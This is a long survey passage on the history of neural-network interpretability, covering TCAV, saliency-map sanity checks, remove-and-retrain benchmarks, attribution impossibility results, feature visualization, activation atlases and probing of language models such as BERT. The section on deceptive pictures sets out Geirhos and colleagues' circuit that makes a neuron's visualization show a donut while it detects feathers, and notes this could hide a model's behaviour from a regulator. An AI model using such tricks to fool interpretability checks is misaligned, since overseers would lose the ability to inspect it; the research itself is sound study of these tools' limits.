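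Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2013, when random directions produced top images as coherent as those of real neurons. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether a concept's scores differ reliably from 0.5, and discard the concept if they don't.

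They applied TCAV to InceptionV1 and to Inception v3, a later version. For the zebra class, "striped" was the most important concept in every layer where the vectors passed the test. In layer mixed4a, "dotted" also scored high for zebras, but the test removed it. TCAV also linked "red" to fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" to aprons. Using only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine, they showed that the dumbbell class was more sensitive to "arms" than to the other concepts tested. This supports the guess in *Inceptionism* about the arms in its dumbbell pictures.

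The team also built a test in which they could estimate which concept a network was using. They wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results.

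They then showed 50 people online saliency maps from two of the networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. People correctly judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The scores behind the maps could still be correct, since the experiment tested what people concluded from the maps.

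Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). At level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use to diagnose that level and low for an unrelated sign. At level 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. This matched its known error of often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The medical expert working with the team said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The paper does not report an attempt to correct the network.

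TCAV also has weaknesses. The score uses only the sign of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. Because S is a gradient at a single point, it can be zero for a concept that has already had its full effect, as in the function F. The vector also represents whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the researcher meant. When the team used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs were full of suits. The classifier in step 3 is what this report calls a probe, and researchers later trained probes on language models and game-playing networks.

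### Maps from untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Most of them were at Google Brain, and the team included Been Kim, the lead researcher on TCAV. An edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training or network, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. A person who sees a bird's outline in a map may therefore conclude that the network recognised the bird, when the outline comes straight from the photograph.

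In the first test, the team replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages, and computed a new map after each. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change as the learning disappears. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes. In the second test, they trained the small networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

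Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels into a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. In the first test, the maps from both failed methods hardly changed however many layers the team randomised. Medical-imaging researchers had already used Guided Backpropagation as one step in a method for detecting shadows in ultrasound images.

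Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in the map after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both results follow from the method's formula, which multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are random.

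Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended their method against an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They said the correlations on handwritten digits were high because the analysis dropped the signs of the scores and included black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and score zero for every network if the baseline is black, so two maps correlate strongly whatever the other pixels score. Among the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation, so the remaining similarity came from the digit.

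The two teams largely agree on the numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, published after this reply, reports results with and without the attributions' signs. Sundararajan and Taly blame the way researchers drew the maps, though they explicitly do not claim that attribution methods are trustworthy, but Adebayo and colleagues blame the habit of judging maps by eye. Under either explanation, the visible shape of the bird in an ordinary saliency map is not evidence that the network learned anything about birds.

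Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond mostly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even when the method is not at fault. To avoid this, they designed tasks in which the correct map for the trained network differs from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

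On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test. This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps are independent of the network, though the comparison rests mainly on looking at example maps. On ordinary photographs, the method's maps still barely change when the network loses everything it has learned, so the result does not make the method safe to use there. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing the test is not enough to show that one method is better than another.

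### Removing pixels and retraining

A randomization test shows whether a map depends on the network, but not whether the highlighted pixels matter. The direct way to test that is to delete those pixels and see whether accuracy falls. But accuracy can also fall because the altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on, the problem that had led Sundararajan's team to axioms. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 76.68% on ImageNet, but only about 0.5% when they removed 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage scored 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures and not from the loss of information.

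Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures.

The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. These are the ImageNet results after removing 90% of the pixels:

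| Basis for removing pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either, but two variants did far better than the other methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both ignore the sign of a score, but that explains only a small part of the gain, since squaring a single map helped only slightly. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest, though they noticed that these two methods removed whole objects while the others removed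 scattered pixels.

That observation suggests a limit of the benchmark. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new network can make up for scattered missing pixels more easily than for a whole missing object, such as a bird. ROAR would therefore favour methods that produce smooth blobs, even if the original network did not rely on every pixel in them. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this. In its tests on small photographs, removing up to 70% of the pixels, as chosen by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, did not reduce accuracy, while GradCAM's smooth maps did well, and blurring the paper's own maps improved their result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

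*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, much as a person could recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain. If the original recognised a bird by its beak and the new one learns to use the feathers, removing the beak will barely reduce accuracy, even though the attribution map was right about the original. A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method. The benchmark did show that a fall in accuracy without retraining is little evidence that a method works, and many earlier evaluations had relied on that test.

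### What no attribution method can show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues studied the limits of a whole class of attribution methods rather than testing particular ones. The class includes every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients. They proved that, if the possible models are varied enough, then for any feature score and any behaviour near the input, some model will have both.

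A case with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare two functions:

- f₁(x) = x/2, which rises steadily.
- f₂(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that, which rises to 2 and then falls.

Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution score of 1 for both. But at x = 2, a small increase in x raises f₁ and lowers f₂. If x were an applicant's savings and the output were a bank's credit score, the applicant could not learn from the attribution whether saving a little more would help. The paper proves that a test relying on the attribution alone can do no better than random guessing at distinguishing such models.

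The plain gradient gives this applicant the correct answer, since it measures small changes, but it is unsuited to explaining how the output got from 0 to 1. Much of the earlier dispute had treated attribution as one problem with one right answer. The theorem does not establish how often trained networks behave like f₂, so it does not show that a given map is wrong. It does mean that anyone who wants to know the effect of a change has to measure it, for example by making the change and rerunning the network.

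*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when inputs rise and fall together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. One training run may produce a network that uses the left pixel, and another a network that uses the right, with identical predictions. If a ranking of the pixels by importance is faithful to each network, it changes between runs. If it stays the same, it must leave the two pixels tied. The paper proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to the network, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A computer program has checked the proof.

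### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Attribution methods remained in use after these results. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes financial case studies and a template for warning practitioners and regulators about unstable rankings, which indicates that such rankings still matter in finance and regulation. In their 2026 review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí describe attribution methods as useful diagnostic tools with intuitive results, but warn that users often trust them too much. They note that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can produce quite different rankings of the inputs. In their view, these methods measure how sensitive an output is to its inputs but do not explain how the network computes it.

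Computer vision researchers now use the randomization test to help justify new saliency maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret and repeats Adebayo and colleagues' test on the classifier's saliency maps. The maps changed substantially when the researchers randomized the weights, which they took as a sign that the highlighted regions reflect what the model uses. Given Yona and Greenfeld's objection, passing the test is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that the regions do.

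Researchers also still use attribution in mechanistic interpretability. The version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* presented at a 2026 workshop on the subject calls attribution a foundational building block of such work. In attribution patching, for example, researchers use gradients to estimate how much each internal activation of a language model matters. They can check any estimate by changing that activation and running the model again.

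## Pictures of what a network detects, 2017 to 2019

In November 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert at Google returned to the optimized images of 2015 to show what single parts of a network detect, and not only which inputs mattered. Their article, *Feature Visualization*, came with pictures of every channel in InceptionV1. They still generated each image by gradient ascent from random noise. Their main contribution was a set of techniques that made the images clear enough to interpret.

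### What to maximise

The picture depends on what the researcher maximises, which can be one neuron at one position, a channel over all positions, a whole layer (as in DeepDream) or the logit of a class. The team maximised channels for most of their pictures. For classes, they got better pictures by maximising logits than by maximising probabilities, and suggested that probabilities may be harder to optimise. Simonyan and colleagues had also used logits.

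Collecting the photographs that most activate a channel would be easier than optimizing an image, but those photographs also show whatever usually appears with the feature the channel detects. For a channel that responds to dogs' eyes, for example, they show whole dog faces. The team argued that optimization isolates what causes the activation, because it adds to the image only what raises the activation.

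### Where the noise comes from

Without constraints, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly and seem closely related to adversarial examples. The team did not fully understand these patterns, but they traced them partly to the layers that shrink the image. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, and pixel 4 to only one. If all the weights are 1, the gradient of the summed outputs is 2, 1, 2 for pixels 3, 4 and 5. Gradient ascent then brightens every second pixel faster, whatever the neuron detects.

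Earlier researchers had penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at every step, but both methods also weaken real edges. Others had used a second network trained to generate realistic images. This gave the most photorealistic pictures, but nobody could tell which details came from the network under study and which from the generator. The team mainly used two other techniques.

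One method was to alter the image slightly at random before each step. The researchers shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works only when exactly aligned with the network's grid loses its effect after these changes, but a dog's ear remains recognizable.

The other was to change the coordinates in which the search takes place. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so broad areas of light and dark vary much more than fine detail. The team described each image as a sum of waves of different widths (its Fourier components), scaled so that every width has the same typical strength in photographs, and let gradient ascent adjust the waves instead of the pixels. They also removed the correlations between colours. With only two pixels, a and b, there are two waves. One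 (u) raises both pixels, and the other (v) raises a and lowers b:

a = u + 0.1v

b = u − 0.1v

The factor 0.1 reflects how little neighbouring pixels usually differ. For a neuron that computes 2a − b, a step of size 0.1 in the ordinary coordinates adds 0.2 to a and subtracts 0.1 from b, so the difference between the pixels grows by 0.3. In the new coordinates the neuron computes u + 0.3v. A step of the same size adds 0.1 to u and 0.03 to v, so the difference between the pixels grows by only 0.006.

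Fine contrast can still build up over many steps if the gradient keeps pointing that way. Unlike a penalty, the new coordinates do not change which image scores highest. The team could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different images. The pictures kept improving with more steps, which suggests the search had not finished. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps.

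### Several pictures of one channel

One optimized image may show only one of the things that activate a channel. The first picture of channel 143 in layer mixed4a suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The team then optimized several images together and rewarded them for being different. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(x, y) · hⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

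where hᵢ(x, y) is the activation of channel i at that position. An entry is large when two channels are active in the same places, so the table describes the image's textures regardless of where they are. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images, and it is highest when the textures differ most.

For channel 143, some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the team changed their description to "mostly fur texture". Photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The diversity term can add unrelated details, including eyes, because it pushes the images to differ. It also showed that some channels have no single meaning, such as one in mixed4e that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

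The team therefore asked, as Szegedy and colleagues had in 2013, whether neurons are the right units to study. They found that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. This is weak evidence, because they reported it as their experience, without measurements, and hand-picked the random directions shown in the article. Some combinations of neurons produced sensible pictures. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They admitted that they had almost no idea how to find the meaningful directions.

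### Joining the pictures to attribution

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined pictures of channels with attribution to find out whether a channel mattered for a particular decision, which its picture alone does not show. They ran a photograph of a Labrador retriever through InceptionV1 and listed the most active channels by picture instead of number. The display showed a floppy ear where a researcher would otherwise have read that channel 538 was slightly active. They preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in droopiness, length and surroundings.

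They then multiplied each channel's activation by the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" logit to estimate how much channels such as the ear detector had raised that class's score. The same calculation between two hidden layers estimates which earlier channels contributed most to the ear detector's activation.

These displays quickly became too large to read, because a layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. The team reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, which finds groups of channels that tend to be active together. Suppose a layer has three channels with these activations (the numbers are invented):

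| Position in the photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table. The first is (2, 1, 0), with strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The second is (0, 0, 3), with strengths 0, 0 and 1. A researcher can now look at one picture for "ear" and one for "grass", each with a map of where the group is active. With real activations, the match is only approximate. The method allows no negative numbers, which in the team's experience made the groups more meaningful. However, each photograph needs its own set of groups.

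The team discussed at length whether anyone should trust these displays. They accepted that many attribution methods were unreliable, but argued that attribution between adjacent layers was reliable because the connection between them is almost linear. They had chosen InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not know why, so their success with it is weak evidence about other networks. They also warned that if developers trained a network to look good in such a display, the display might come to mislead them.

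In a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Google released Lucid, a software library for making these pictures. Its online notebooks let anyone reproduce the article's images by clicking a button, without installing anything. Researchers elsewhere could now apply the methods to other networks.

### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI looked for an overview of the combinations of neurons that occur across a whole dataset. They made an atlas of a layer in five steps:

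1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and record the layer's activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Draw an image for each cell by gradient ascent towards its average vector.
5. Label the cell with the class whose logit these activations raise most, estimated with gradients.

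In the fourth step, the team changed the objective. For an average vector v and the image's own activation vector h, they maximised

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and smaller when they do not. Let v be (1, 0). The dot product with v is 3 for (3, 4) but only 2 for (2, 0), even though (2, 0) points the same way as v. Setting n = 2 multiplies each dot product by the square of the cosine, which lowers the score of (3, 4) to 1.08 and leaves (2, 0) at 2.

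The atlas of the middle layer mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. The team could also highlight the cells that supported one class. In mixed4d, cells showing windows, cranes and water supported "fireboat". The windows supported "streetcar" more strongly, but the two classes differed in their backgrounds, which were water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars.

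The most useful atlases compared two similar classes. In the comparison of frying pans and woks, something like noodles appeared on the wok side. The team suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. In another comparison, one detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The team predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a great white shark. When they pasted in a small baseball, the top class changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

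They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the predicted class in about two out of five photographs, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each one. OpenAI reported a success rate of 45% for noodles in the corner of a frying-pan picture and up to 93% for some other patches. The team also tried patches of random noise to check that the others did more than cover part of the photograph.

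These experiments are much better evidence than a convincing picture, because the researchers used the atlas to predict an error and then produced it. They do not show how often a guess based on an atlas is right, since the team selected the examples and noted that many comparisons suggest no working patch. Patches designed by optimization fool networks far more reliably than patches found with an atlas.

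The atlas can mislead, because vectors close together on the flat map may be far apart in the layer. A cell's average may then be a combination the network never produces. Clustering the original vectors would have reduced this risk, but the team rejected it because the images looked worse and were harder to interpret. The layout also depends on the algorithm's settings. The team found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two networks.

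### Testing the pictures on people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either photographs or optimized images made with the 2017 method.

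In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, and photographs again worked better for both groups. Channels that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones, so the published pictures were probably not unusually easy to interpret.

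Photographs may have had an unfair advantage in this test, because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. The test also could not check the main claim for optimization, that it separates what a channel responds to from what merely appears alongside it. A participant who saw nine dog faces could correctly choose the photograph of a dog without knowing that the channel responded only to the eyes.

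Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could tell which part of an image caused a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square patch. In one copy they placed the patch where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. If the channel responded to a dog's eyes, the right answer was the copy with the eyes visible.

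The team recruited 323 people online and showed each one a single type of example or none. Those who saw optimized images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% or 67% for those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. The differences between the types of example were well within the margin of error. The optimized images gave people some information about causes, but there was no sign that they gave more than photographs did.

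### Networks with deceptive pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) whether the pictures must match what a network does with photographs. The team included Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, and other researchers at Google DeepMind. They built a circuit that makes a neuron respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a donut under feature visualization.

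The circuit uses the network's existing feather neuron F and donut neuron D, and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the course of optimization. With a large constant k, its logic is

B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 12, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B is 0 and C is 12, so A equals F, the feather neuron's activation. During optimization E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A then produces an image of a donut. The classifier can easily distinguish optimized images from photographs because they look different at every stage, from the initial noise to the final picture. It classified 99.49% of test images correctly.

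The team used such circuits to swap the pictures of all the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, and in another version to turn them into the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimized images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does. The team added units that stay inactive below that level, which gave all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues did not know whether this would ever be realistic.

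Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a picture optimized for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than the test, which used only pictures of the output classes, while *Feature Visualization* and the atlases mostly depict hidden layers.

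Finally, they proved that the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to predict its response to other images. Consider two functions of a single input between 0 and 1:

f₁(x) = x¹⁰

f₂(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so feature visualization would give the same result for both. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is about 0.001 and f₂ is about 0.999. The proof covers neural networks in general, so nobody can guarantee that a picture is reliable without knowing much more about the network.

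Defenders of feature visualization can still argue that it is useful within limits. The pictures raised people's accuracy well above chance, and atlases helped researchers find real errors in an unaltered network. Only someone with access to the network and a wish to deceive would build the deceptive circuits. The proof assumes that the user has only the two extreme images, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports checking neurons against photographs that activated them to different degrees. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods. The evidence does count against using the pictures to audit someone else's model, and against the claim that they reveal causes better than photographs do.

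### Newer vision models

The 2017 method works poorly on many newer networks. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer tested it on ResNet-50 and on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and mostly got repetitive patterns. They also tested MACO, a 2023 method that sets the strength of each Fourier component to match a typical photograph and optimizes only how the components line up.

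Their own method, VITAL, matches distributions of activations instead of maximising one activation. It adjusts the image until each channel in a few layers has about the same distribution as it has for a set of reference photographs. If a channel's activations at three positions are (5, 1, 3) and the reference values are 0, 2 and 4, VITAL pairs them in order of size and moves the activations towards (4, 0, 2). This discourages repetition, because a channel that is highly active everywhere does not match the photographs.

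To check whether the pictures were recognisable, Görgün and colleagues had CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text, name the class in each one. These are the shares it named correctly at the first attempt:

| Images | Made for ResNet-50 | Made for a vision transformer (ViT-L-16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 method | 6.73% | 1.67% |
| MACO | 12.87% | 3.93% |
| VITAL | 66.62% | 68.17% |
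| Real photographs | 69.11% | 64.78% |

In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. But what makes a picture recognisable may come from the reference photographs. If most photographs of woks contain noodles, noodles could appear in the picture for "wok" even if the network did not respond to them. For neurons inside the network, VITAL reduces this risk by weighting activations with an attribution method, so the picture is only as reliable as that method. VITAL would probably do well on the similarity test by Geirhos and colleagues, but mainly because it makes activations resemble those of photographs, which is close to what the test measures.

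Other researchers have kept using activation maximization or have turned to image generators. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied one version of it to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that activate a chosen unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that this approach loses information, especially for units inside the network, and proposes an alternative called EnergyDPS.

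In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used gradient ascent to create images that raise the human brain activity predicted by a model. As neuroscientists would expect, the images for early visual areas showed simple, small-scale patterns, and those for an area that responds to faces contained face-like features. However, the face area's images raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did, so Bladon and Bent regard them as exaggerated, adversarial stimuli and not as typical examples of what the area responds to.

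## Testing what language and chess networks encode, 2017 to 2023

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, which works for the brightness of a pixel but not for words. Researchers who studied language networks therefore mostly took text that people had labelled, ran it through a network, and tested whether the activations predicted the labels.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). They had trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM with 4,096 neurons, which read the text in order and updated the neurons' values after each byte. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

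The team then ran labelled reviews through the trained network and fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each unit's final activation by a weight and adds up the results. They also penalised the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One unit stood out for how much it contributed. On film reviews from IMDB, its activations fell into two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together and 94.09% for the best published method at the time.

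Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains. The figures do not quite show that, because the other 4,095 units could carry the same information. Training a classifier on only those other units would have tested this.

They also intervened on the unit, which Google's team had not done with the cat neuron, by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1 the network produced praise for products including a hammock and a pair of trousers, and at −1 it produced complaints. Some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The team printed random samples and did not measure how often the text matched the setting, but the experiment is still good evidence that the network uses the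 unit when generating text.

Nobody knew why sentiment had ended up in one neuron. The team suggested that an LSTM's update rule, which multiplies units one by one, may make concepts more likely to align with single units. They also warned that the network's representations depended on its training data. On Yelp business reviews, a ten-thousandfold increase in labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, possibly because the product reviews used for training rarely mention topics such as hospitality.

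### Linear probes

The classifier that led to the sentiment neuron is a linear probe. Training it leaves the network's own weights fixed. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

p = softmax(A*h* + b)

For each label, A holds a row of weights and b holds a bias. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose *h* is (2, −1), the row for "noun" is (1, 0), the row for "verb" is (0.5, 1), and the biases are 0. The scores are 2 and 0, so the probe gives "noun" a probability of 88%.

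Each row of A is a direction in the space of activations, and TCAV finds its concept vectors with the same kind of classifier. Hewitt and Liang recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that three groups independently introduced linear probes for the inner layers of networks in 2016. Some researchers preferred probes with a hidden layer of their own, because a network might encode a property in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

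### Grammar and meaning in BERT

Many of these studies examined BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its main training task was to fill in words hidden from a sentence, so its attention heads draw on the words on both sides of a position. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) investigated where different kinds of linguistic information appear in BERT's 24 layers. Older language software worked in stages, first marking parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, finding names, working out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally deciding which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference).

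For each of eight such tasks they trained a series of probes. The probe for layer 0 had only the word vectors, without context, and each later probe could also use one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If a task's score is 80 at layer 0 and 84, 90 and 92 at the next three layers, the improvements are 4, 6 and 2, and the expected layer is (1 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 12, or about 1.8.

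Parts of speech came first, followed by the structure of phrases, links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network. This order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes identified it as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organisation, which is correct for a team. Tenney and colleagues interpreted this as later information correcting an earlier decision. The sequence fits that interpretation, but they did not test it by changing the earlier result to see whether the later one followed. They also warned that a probe can miss information that is present, and that finding information doesn't show how the network uses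 it.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied how the same network arranges this information in space. Hewitt and Manning had found that, after a suitable linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly equals the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The Google team explained why the distance is squared. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, a chain of three words sits at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first and last words are two links apart, and their squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2. The same construction works for any tree, whereas unsquared distance fails as soon as one word has three dependents, because that word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of them.

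The team also collected 1,000 sentences containing the word "die" and plotted BERT's vectors for it. The vectors formed separate clusters for three meanings, and within one cluster their position varied with the number of people who died. To measure how well the vectors separated the senses of many words, the team averaged the vectors for each sense in labelled text and assigned each new example to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on a standard test, compared with 70.1 for ELMo, an earlier language network, and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

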